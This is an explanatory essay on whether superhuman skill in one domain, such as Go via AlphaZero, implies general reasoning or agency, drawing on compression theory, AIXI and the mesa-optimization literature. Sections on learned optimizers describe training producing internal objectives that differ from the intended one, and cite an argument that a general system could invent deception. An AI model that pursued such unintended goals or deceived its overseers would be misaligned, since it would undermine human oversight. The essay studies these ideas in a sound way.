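# General Algorithms Within One Domain and General Intelligence Across Domains

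## Three things the word "general" can describe

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Some networks play Go or chess better than any human, others predict the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and none of these can do anything else. People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about what to conclude from such systems. Some think that a network can master so large a field only by learning to reason, and that learning to reason also gives it goals. Others cite the same networks as proof that a system can master one field without becoming capable in others. Some researchers doubt that these networks found a general method even for Go, and suspect that they learned a large collection of special-case rules.

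Much of the disagreement comes from the word "general". People apply it to a trained network within its own field, to a trained network across fields, and to the training procedure. Go is a useful example for distinguishing these uses because mathematicians know exactly how many legal positions it has.

### Why a Go network cannot be a table

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172 according to MathWorld's *Go*. Only about 1.2 percent of these are legal, since the rules remove any connected group of stones that has no empty point beside it. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the legal positions exactly. The count took over 250,000 processor-hours and came to roughly 2.08 × 10^170.

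AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) reported that it took only the stones on the board as input and used a single network, which came in a smaller and a larger size. Cazenave (2021), in *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, built networks of the same depth and width, with somewhat different output layers, and counted 23,642,469 parameters in the smaller and 47,266,149 in the larger. Even for the larger one, there are about 4.4 × 10^162 legal Go positions per parameter. Counting rotations and reflections of a position as one reduces this by at most a factor of eight, leaving at least 5.5 × 10^161.

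So the network does not store a list of positions with a good move for each. A table could be far smaller if it left out the positions no game would ever reach, which are nearly all of them, but the network also does well on positions that were never in its training data. Cazenave trained his networks on games by KataGo, then the strongest available Go program, and tested them on 100,000 positions from games he had kept out of training. Both networks picked KataGo's own move about 55 percent of the time, while a random legal move would match perhaps once in two hundred tries. Doubling the parameters changed that figure by a tenth of a percentage point, whereas a table would presumably have gained more from the extra space. A network of a different design, with 30 million parameters, reached 61 percent.

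The arithmetic rules out a full lookup table but doesn't establish what the networks do instead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described an intermediate case, a table that answers each new input with the stored answer for the most similar old one. Such a table can handle new inputs if they are close enough to stored ones. With enough examples, packed densely enough, it could reach a high level at any video game. Chollet thought the deep networks of 2019 were conceptually close to this. Finding out what Go and chess networks compute takes experiments.

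### The trained model and the method that trained it

A domain is a set of problems that share a form of input, a form of output and a standard of success. All positions in Go make up one domain, and all multiplications of two whole numbers another. Long multiplication is an in-domain general algorithm because it gives the right answer for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs nobody has ever multiplied, but it solves no other kind of problem. Cross-domain reasoning is the ability to work out good answers in domains with different objects and rules, including some unfamiliar ones.

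Both of those are properties of a finished system. The learning method, the procedure that produces a network, can be general even when the network is not. The standard example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, plus one number that estimates how the game will end. A tree search uses these outputs to play out possible continuations and choose a move. The program plays both sides of a game this way, starting from random parameters. Training then adjusts the parameters to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The program then plays more games with the improved network.

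Nothing in that loop is specific to Go. DeepMind ran it on chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go with the same architecture and settings, changing only the random noise that encourages exploration, which it scaled to the number of legal moves in each game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero 60 games to 40.

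It was not obvious that this would work. The rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and concern neighbouring points, which suits a network that applies the same small filters at every location. Chess suits such a network less well because pawns move only forward, castling differs between the two sides, and a queen can cross the board in one move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one can be "general *and* strong".

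That description fits the method but not any of the networks, because DeepMind "trained a separate instance of *AlphaZero* for each game". The chess network takes an encoding of chess pieces as input and outputs probabilities for chess moves, so it cannot accept a Go position. To get a Go player, DeepMind trained again from random parameters. The three resulting networks were each a narrow superhuman system, better than the best humans in one domain and without ability elsewhere. The method itself is limited to games whose rules are given in advance, so that the program can simulate play, and that end in a clear result it can learn from.

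### Compression and description length

If a network of 47 million parameters plays well in far more positions than it could store, it must use regularities that hold across many positions. Information theory makes this exact through compression, which means using the regularities in data to describe it in fewer bits. A formula links compression to prediction. If a model gives a symbol probability p, the ideal code for that symbol is −log2 p bits long, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 takes three.

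Suppose a message has 1,000 symbols, each of them A, B, C or D. Without a model of the message, each symbol takes two bits, for a total of 2,000. But suppose half the symbols are A, a quarter are B, an eighth are C and an eighth are D.

| Symbol | Predicted probability | Code | Bits | Times in message | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 250 | 500 |
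| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 125 | 375 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 125 | 375 |

The message now takes 1,750 bits. If D also comes after every C and nowhere else, a model with that rule predicts each D with certainty. Each D then takes −log2 1 = 0 bits, which saves another 375 bits.

Encoding data with a regularity it doesn't have makes the code longer on average. If the four symbols had been equally common, the code in the table would have averaged 2.25 bits per symbol, which is worse than using no model. The reason is Kraft's inequality, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses to tie codes to probabilities. It applies when no symbol's code is the beginning of another's, so that a reader can tell where each one stops. If the code lengths are ℓ, the sum of 2^−ℓ over all symbols cannot exceed 1. The sum for the table is already 1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8), so a shorter code for one symbol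 means a longer code for some other.

The more regular a message is, the more it can be compressed. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The most regular one repeats a pattern, so a short program can print it and only has to store where to stop. This takes a number of bits on the order of the logarithm of the sequence's length. The second has no pattern and almost certainly can't be compressed at all. The third can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its length.

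There is a catch in all this, which is that the receiver needs the model as well as the coded message. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) therefore counts both:

description length = bits to state the model + bits to state the data, given the model

If the code table above takes 50 bits to write down, the total is 1,800 bits, still less than 2,000. A "model" that contains the whole message leaves no data to encode, but the model itself takes 2,000 bits, so this table of answers compresses nothing, and it can't predict symbol 1,001. Under the minimum description length principle, a learner chooses the model with the smallest total. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states this as the rule of inference that the best explanation of the data is the shortest description of it.

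A short rule that fits many known cases should also hold for new ones, mostly because there are so few short rules. At most 2^30 different rules fit into 30 bits. A worthless rule that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time gets 100 in a row right with probability 2^−100, so the chance that at least one worthless 30-bit rule does so is at most 2^30 × 2^−100, or 2^−70, which is less than one in 10^21. If a 30-bit rule passes that test, luck is not a plausible explanation. This guarantee disappears for 100-bit rules, because 100 bits are enough to write down the 100 answers.

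The argument has two weaknesses that matter for the dispute over networks. First, it applies only to new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. Second, it is much less effective at excluding rules that are nearly right. A rule that is correct 90 percent of the time answers 100 questions correctly often enough that some 30-bit rule of this sort may well pass, and excluding them all takes something like 1,000 questions. A heuristic, meaning a rule that works in some cases of a domain and can fail in others, is this sort of rule.

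AlphaZero's training reduces a quantity that includes the term −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) is the search's probability for move a and p(a) is the network's. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this term is the average code length of the search's moves under the network's predictions. A network that gives equal probability to all 362 options on an empty Go board (361 points and a pass) needs about 8.5 bits to encode a move, and one that gives the right move a probability of 1/2 needs one bit. Training also penalizes large parameter values, which is loosely like counting the bits needed to describe the network itself.

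However, a network's description length can't be read directly from its parameter count. Many different settings of 47 million parameters may play almost identically, in which case most of the digits carry no information about Go. The prequential code avoids this problem by not encoding the parameters. It trains the network on the data in order, counts the bits needed to encode each new item using the network's current prediction, and adds them up. A network that learns quickly from few examples gets a short total.

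### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet's proposed definition of intelligence also centres on learning quickly from few examples. He separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it and how much experience it has had, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the efficiency. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by adding training data until the examples cover the task. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

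Chollet also grades systems by how widely they generalize. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee (his example is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen). Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he saw it only in living things. A network that plays well throughout Go shows local generalization on this scale. Go has a vast number of positions, but that number measures the size of the domain and gives little indication of how much its problems differ from one another.

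*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet's definition has it, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC, the set of abstract puzzles Chollet designed as a test, may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle. Neither objection justifies inferring general ability from a single skill, and Chollet's case against that inference is the part that matters here.

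### From compression to agency in three steps

The disputed inference goes like this:

1. The system compresses a vast domain.
2. So it reasons generally.
3. So it is an agent.

The inference from the first line to the second has a long history. In 1973 the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell observed that humans use planning, search, several kinds of learning and more to play chess. On Chollet's reading, Newell and his contemporaries assumed that a machine would need these general abilities to master the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using a large search and hand-tuned rules for judging positions, but it could do nothing else. Chollet concludes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". He explains that the inference comes naturally because it is sound for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must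 have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a program may have acquired its skill in another way.

Deep Blue's engineers, though, wrote its shortcuts themselves, whereas the modern argument concerns networks that had to find regularities on their own under pressure to be compact. Defenders of the argument hold that over a wide enough range of problems, the most compact solution is a general-purpose search that can take on almost any goal. The AlphaZero networks do not refute this, since each was trained on only one game, but they do show that a domain can be astronomically large without containing the range of problems the argument requires. The first line implies only that the model has captured regularities of its own domain, and the second line needs a further reason to think those regularities are useful elsewhere.

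The step to agency needs its own argument. Agency means, at a minimum, choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal. A system could conceivably work out good answers in any field when asked, without ever choosing an answer for its effects. Conversely, AlphaZero, together with its search, chooses moves for their expected effect on the result of the game, but has no ability outside that game. If that is enough for agency, a system can reach the third line without reaching the second. Anyone who thinks it is not enough has to say what is missing.

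## The case that compression leads to general-purpose search and goals

The theoretical support for moving from compression to general intelligence comes from an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The minimum description length principle picks a single model, whereas Solomonoff's method keeps every program that could have produced the data and gives the short ones more weight. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, writes the weight of a sequence x as

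M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Suppose only two programs fit the symbols so far. One is 10 bits long and continues with a 1, and the other is 13 bits long and continues with a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the method predicts a 1 with probability 8/9. If a 0 turns up, the shorter program drops out.

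Intelligence tests reward the same preference for short rules. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. If k is the position in the sequence, the rules 2k and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 both fit. The longer rule makes the next number 58, but the test-setter expects 10, which the shorter rule gives.

Solomonoff proved that for any sequence a computer program can generate, the probability his prediction method assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1 as the sequence grows. No computer can run the method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually finish. Franz still takes the proof as a guide and concludes that research on general intelligence should aim at general data compression. But the proof is about a method that can compress any sequence a program can generate,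 so it guarantees nothing about a network trained only to compress Go.

### AIXI adds a planner and a reward

A predictor doesn't act. Decision theory covers action, but it assumes that the agent already knows how likely each outcome is. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, joined the two theories, so that Solomonoff's method supplies the probabilities and decision theory uses them. The resulting agent, AIXI, works in cycles:

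1. It receives an observation and a number, the reward.
2. The predictor weighs all the computable environments that fit the history so far.
3. The planner works through possible future actions and observations. It averages over the observations, using the predictor's probabilities, and takes the maximum wherever the agent has a choice.
4. AIXI performs the action with the highest expected total reward.

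The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber describes AIXI in *The New AI* as Solomonoff's prediction scheme combined with an "expectimax computation", which is the third step above.

AIXI gets its knowledge from compression, but its goal comes from the reward and the instruction to maximize it. A game from Legg and Hutter's paper illustrates this. Someone tosses two coins, and the player wins both by correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. AIXI's predictor would learn these frequencies and which guesses win. But if a programmer made the planner choose the lowest expected reward instead of the highest, the player would never guess one, even with the same predictor and knowledge. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) credits Solomonoff's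 scheme with solving passive prediction and traces the other half of AIXI to sequential decision theory.

Like its predictor, AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter also constructed a version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t, but its computing time grows as t × 2^l, doubling with each extra bit of program length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a more practical approximation that predicts with a compression-style algorithm and plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without any game-specific programming. Its predictor looks back only a limited number of symbols, though, and Franz doubted that anyone could extend the method past that limit, because the number of possibilities grows rapidly as a problem gains variables (the curse of dimensionality). AlphaZero has a similar design. It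 learns to make predictions through training, but its programmers supplied the search and the aim of winning.

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence, which in their words "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where π is the agent, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. A system that only plays chess scores in a tiny part of this sum. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

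AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still treats this kind of universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. But *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the measure's weights.

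The definition already contains goals, which matters more for the dispute about agency. Legg and Hutter grant that something might be abstractly intelligent without having any objective, but they exclude such cases because the intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable for a measure, but citing the measure to show that intelligence brings goals with it assumes the conclusion. AIXI does show that a good enough compressor combined with a planner would make a general agent, but it doesn't show whether training would ever produce the planner if nobody built one in.

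### When training produces an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Producing good results isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. A trained network that meets the definition is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective is called its mesa-objective.

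Somebody or something has to do the work of finding good actions. Training can do it in advance by tuning the network's reactions, or the network can do it on the spot by searching. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates, so that singling out one policy among 1,024 takes ten bits. They then imagine an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. To build a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and whatever remains goes into tuning, spread evenly over the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

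(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. The reason variety favours search is that tuning for one situation is no help in another, while the search works at full strength in all of them.

The paper does not specify f. Suppose it is x², so that each added bit of search uses more of the budget than the last, and let P be 1,000. One more bit of search then adds 1 to the total and subtracts about 2x/N. The gain and loss balance at x = N/2, if the budget allows it.

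| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits spent on building search (x²) | Search per situation (x) | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1 |

With two kinds of situation, search is hardly worth the trouble. From about 64 kinds upward, the entire budget goes into it.

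This depends heavily on f. A search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place, in which case f includes a large constant term. If that term adds 900 bits to x², search isn't worthwhile until N passes 100, and if it adds more than 1,000 bits, search is never worthwhile.

Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a search algorithm takes roughly the same amount of description however varied the environment is, because search is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. That assumption is doubtful, because efficient search usually exploits the structure of the problem. Finding the longest path through a network of points is very hard in general, but easy if the connections all run one way and never loop back. A search algorithm that uses such a shortcut has to include it, so its description grows as more varied problems require more shortcuts.

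The paper concedes that N depends on how one divides an environment into instances. The legal positions in Go do not each need an unrelated policy, so N could be small for Go.

### One maze and all mazes

Variety may not be necessary if training favours short descriptions strongly enough. A route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to write down, one for each turn. A program that can solve any maze has a fixed length, so it is shorter than the route if the maze is long enough. Training on a single maze could then produce a program that solves any maze. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about Go, chess and shogi, which have a vast number of positions but can all be played well with one short strategy, tree search guided by heuristics.

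The maze solver is an in-domain general algorithm and also an optimizer. Its objective is to reach the exit, and it is useful only for mazes. So if this argument works, compression leads to search and a limited kind of goal without requiring cross-domain reasoning.

A large collection of heuristics could presumably replace search in many domains, but not in all of them. Imagine a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no known pattern. The first player wins if the code begins with a 1 after ten turns. Unless a player has memorized an impossibly large table, they can choose well only by trying out the continuations. Heuristics work much better in chess and in most tasks that people care about.

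Whether a network learns to search also depends on how it is trained and designed. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the parameters in small steps, so it can reach a search procedure only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way. Larger networks, and networks that can store intermediate results, can represent such a procedure more easily. A penalty on description length favours search, but because searching is slow, a penalty on computing time favours ready-made heuristics. A network also benefits less from learning to search if programmers have already written a search by hand. By that reasoning, AlphaZero's built-in tree search makes its network less likely to contain a search of its own.

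A learned optimizer has an objective by definition, but no programmer chose it; it is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, though humans sometimes decide not to have children.

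The paper presents all this as theory about systems more advanced than those of 2019. It also acknowledges that it is assuming search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

### Why the search might accept any goal

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that training should favour general-purpose search, which takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for reaching it. A maze solver is narrower because it can only plan routes through mazes.

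Such a search would set some constraints aside, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution to guide the search for a full plan. Listing complete plans and testing them one by one would be far too slow. Someone planning a trip to the shops starts from the tightest constraint, perhaps the one free hour in the calendar, and chooses the shop and the route afterwards. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, is a rough guide to where to explore. Straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, but dropping constraints to get a guide works in many fields. The guides also depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a person who is short of time does well to begin with the calendar whether they are planning a meeting or a vacation.

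Wentworth expects training to find this sort of search partly because compact policies are easier for training to find. Take a toy network with 100 parameters, each either 0 or 1. A policy that depends on 40 of them leaves the other 60 free, so 2^60 settings produce it, while only 2^40 settings produce a policy that depends on 60. The compact policy fills about a million times more of the parameter space, so training is far more likely to come across it. If the training problems are also varied, the policy has to be general to do well. A policy that is both compact and general should consist of a few widely useful parts rather than many specialized ones.

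The last step in the argument relies on recursion. A route planner can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by looking for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and then one from Sacramento onward. Each leg is a search problem with its own goal. If the destination is an input, one procedure can handle every leg, whereas a design with Seattle built in would need a separate procedure for each stop on the way, so the compact design is retargetable.

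Wentworth limited this claim to architectures that can express such a search and environments that vary enough. He did not say how much variation is enough, and experiments on the variety of training tasks are the natural place to look for a number. The claim also covers only planning, not gathering information, modelling the world or carrying out the plan.

Retargetable search also has to get its goal from somewhere. A phone's route planner is retargetable within its domain, but it does nothing until somebody enters a destination. If Wentworth is right, training tends to produce search that can take different goals, which leaves open what goal it will pursue.

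### Whether training favours short descriptions

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, replied that the compactness argument is wrong for current machine learning. In his account, large networks generalize because training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, gives their parameters a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). Parameters with a small norm do not necessarily have a short description. A thousand random numbers close to zero have a small norm but a long description, while a thousand copies of the number 50 have a large norm but a very short description.

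He also had doubts about the counting argument. If good policies leave most parameters free, engineers should be able to distil a model like GPT-3 by training a network with ten or a hundred times fewer parameters to imitate it. He thought that in practice they could reduce the number by perhaps a factor of two before performance collapsed.

The point about distillation is the weaker of his objections. Even if only half of a network's dimensions are free, that is a lot, since 20 extra free parameters multiplied the number of settings in the toy network by a million. The free directions may also be combinations of many parameters, in which case engineers could not simply remove individual parameters. Defenders of compactness replied that norm and description length, though different, may be related. Networks with fewer independent internal features seem to occupy broader regions of good solutions,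 though the defenders had only preliminary mathematics for this.

Vendrov kept his objection but said Wentworth's account had moved him substantially toward expecting search to emerge, because general methods for generating heuristics exist. He thought recursion would add to the pressure toward search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same parts repeatedly to their own results, and not in transformers, the design behind most language models. Language models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer have since gained a form of this reuse.

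Generality can also be useful for reasons other than compactness. If an agent keeps meeting situations unlike any before and failure is fatal, it cannot survive by relying on stored answers, no matter how much storage it has.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, makes the bolder claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation, which a system cannot partly have in any useful sense. He also compares it to probability theory, which follows from a few simple requirements on sound reasoning. He thinks humans have the corresponding property for thought. They can model any mathematical object, given enough paper, and treat whole systems of objects as new objects with their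 own rules.

Ruthenis argues that goal-directedness is "inextricable from general intelligence" because each step of general reasoning has to aim at something. A mind that invents heuristics must know what they are for, and when it queries its own knowledge, it must specify what would count as an answer. He does not think a general mind must have one fixed goal, and he agrees with Wentworth that it can take on arbitrary goals.

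That conclusion does not establish that a system will have a lasting aim that it carries from one situation to another. An objective such as "find a proof of this statement" can end when the proof is done. To argue for lasting aims, Ruthenis needs the further claim that a general system will end up with desires that match its training objective only superficially.

If Ruthenis is right, limiting a superhuman mathematician's knowledge to mathematics would not make it safe. The branches of mathematics deal with objects that behave in very different ways, and inventing a new branch requires mastering abstractions nobody has met before. Ruthenis argues that a system able to do this also has the machinery to invent deception, and that without this ability it wouldn't be much use. His argument applies much less clearly to proving theorems in existing branches, and hardly at all to Go, where the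 rules never change.

In 2023 Ruthenis believed that language models only recombined abstractions they had already learned, citing their lack of scientific breakthroughs. That evidence is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that software can check. On Ruthenis's view, either these systems have crossed the threshold or the results needed no truly new abstractions, and he admits that outside observers would struggle to tell which. We also can't infer from these results what training on mathematics alone would achieve, because language models learn from text on nearly every subject.

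A reader who replied to Ruthenis doubted that any sharp threshold lies ahead. The reader noted that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required some core of generality, and that engineers then achieved them piece by piece. The reader also used the analogy with computation to argue against a future threshold. Extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, and there is no higher level. If thought works the same way, the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed the threshold, and researchers can learn what they need from the systems they have.

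When the reader asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis answered that animal minds would be more diverse, and that people would be unable to work out why an octopus succeeded at something. People usually can work this out, which fits his view but fits a gradual scale with humans at the top about equally well.

### One general procedure or many narrow ones

Wentworth and Ruthenis both expect general intelligence to have a compact core that training could assemble. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts this with the possibility that general intelligence is an ensemble of many narrow optimizers, each suited to its own kind of problem.

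Franz relays a calculation that supports the idea of a compact core of intelligence. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 715 megabytes. Only 1.5 percent of it encodes genes, perhaps a tenth of those concern intelligence, and humans differ from chimpanzees in about 1 percent of them, which leaves 11 kilobytes. The percentages are rough. More importantly, the genome describes how to grow a brain that learns, so the calculation estimates the size of a learning method, not of a trained mind. It also may not apply to neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues observe that evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, which puts pressure on the brain's structure to be compressible, while gradient descent sets every parameter of a network directly.

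The adult brain looks more like an ensemble. People with prosopagnosia cannot tell faces apart but generally still recognize objects, while a few patients recognize faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano a great deal may develop dedicated circuits for it. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, so at least some of this specialized tissue can learn very different things.

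The essay also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. The usual answer is that real-world problems are nothing like a random sample of possible problems, so a single method could exploit the structure they share. The essay accepts this, but takes the patchwork in the human brain as a hint that real-world problems may not share enough structure for one method to suffice.

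One reply to the essay describes a system that needs a specialized procedure for each field but can create new ones when it meets a new field, so it doesn't fit neatly into either picture. The essay's author agreed that this was the kind of ensemble intended. Such a system would get little better at Go by practicing chess, but it would learn everything faster if it got better at creating procedures.

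Compression could favour this design, since a short program that generates specialists may take fewer bits than the specialists themselves. For a network that only ever gets inputs from one domain, the generator would have to be shorter than the single specialist the network needs, which the maze example suggests is possible. But a generator takes time to run, and a network that must produce its move in one pass has very little time.

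## The case that mastering one domain is a separate achievement

Some systems have mastered a vast domain but can't reason about other subjects. People who cite them conclude that mastering one domain doesn't require general reasoning, and so is a separate achievement. AlphaZero is a superhuman chess player, but its chess network is useless for anything else. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids far better than a person could, but it only predicts structures. Like a Go network, it can't rely on a table of answers, because amino acids come in 20 kinds and even a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130.

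A pocket calculator suggests that mastering one domain is separate from having general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* covers a group of scholars who think AI may already have general intelligence, and even they deny that a calculator has it, "despite superhuman ability at calculations". But people wrote the calculator's procedures, just as IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue's, so one could reply that the engineers did the general reasoning. That reply doesn't work for AlphaZero, which started from random parameters and the rules of the game. AlphaFold is a less clear case because its designers chose both the training and the architecture specifically for proteins, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

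AlphaZero raises a different doubt. Its chess network can only receive chess positions and return chess moves, so a general reasoner locked inside it would look exactly like a specialist. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, warn against a similar mistake. Entering a self-driving car in a chess tournament and calling it unintelligent when it fails would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for how badly they do in the sea. (They still consider chess programs narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.)

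Deep Blue removes most of this doubt for chess, since its engineers knew they had not built a general reasoner into it. A defender of the inference would have to suppose that AlphaZero's training found general reasoning even though a specialized method was available, and that nobody noticed. Go and proteins have no hand-written superhuman program for comparison, so the conclusion there rests more on analogy.

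### Three claims about skill and search

Critics often aim these counterexamples at the whole argument from compression to general intelligence. That argument contains at least three separate claims:

- (a) Superhuman skill in any vast domain requires general reasoning.
- (b) Varied tasks, an expressive architecture and a bias toward simplicity together favour general-purpose search.
- (c) A hard domain favours search within that domain.

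Claim (a) is about *any* vast domain, so a single narrow superhuman system refutes it. Claim (b) is roughly Wentworth's, and AlphaZero is no evidence against it, because each of its networks trained on one game. To test claim (b), researchers would need to train a network on many kinds of problems and then look inside it for a search procedure that works on all of them.

Claim (c), that hard domains favour search, is compatible with narrow systems. Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play, with chess and Go, where the best programs of 2019 relied on explicit search. They suspected that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would have to learn something like a tree search internally. If they are right, that network would contain an optimizer even if it could do nothing but play chess, because the optimizer would only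 need to search through chess moves for a way to win.

Refuting (a) also leaves open whether *some* domains require general reasoning. If a common form of input, output and success is enough to make a domain, then predicting the next word of any text is a single domain, just as Go is. But the texts include chemistry textbooks, court rulings and detective novels, and anyone who could predict all of them very well would have to know a great deal about chemistry, law and human motives. Whether mastering a domain brings breadth therefore depends on what the domain contains, not on its size.

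### What counts as an instance

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model at first seems to conflict with this reading. In that model, search becomes worthwhile once enough kinds of situation each need their own policy. If every legal Go position counts as a separate kind, there are 2 × 10^170 of them, and the whole training budget goes into search. The model therefore appears to predict that a Go network will become a powerful optimizer.

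But it matters what the optimizer searches over. AlphaZero's Go network trained on many positions but only one game, so the model predicts that it would learn a procedure that takes any Go position and looks for a good Go move. There is almost no pressure to search across games. With the numbers used earlier (a budget of 1,000 bits, of which x² are used to build a search that contributes x bits), the best search across games contributes half a bit and raises the total from 1,000 to 1,000.25.

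Hubinger and colleagues compare an environment whose broad features never change while its details are random with one that has two quite different categories of instance, each fairly uniform, and say it is unclear which is more diverse. They suggest holding every level of variety fixed except one. Applied to games, this means that adding Go positions, however many, creates pressure for a search over moves but not for a method that copes with new rules, which requires adding other games.

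### The shortest perfect Go player

The shortest program for a task often uses a very general procedure, so compression might still seem to favour general methods. For games, that procedure is exhaustive minimax, which plays out every possible continuation to the end and then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and otherwise it is lost.

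In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins immediately. With three, the player to move loses, because either move leaves a pile the opponent can clear. With four or five, the player to move can win by reducing the pile to three, and with six the player to move loses again. A minimax program can work this out for any pile, but if it stores no results, it has to play out about 5.7 × 10^20 games for a pile of 100 stones. A program that simply leaves the opponent a multiple of three whenever it can plays just as well and chooses its move instantly.

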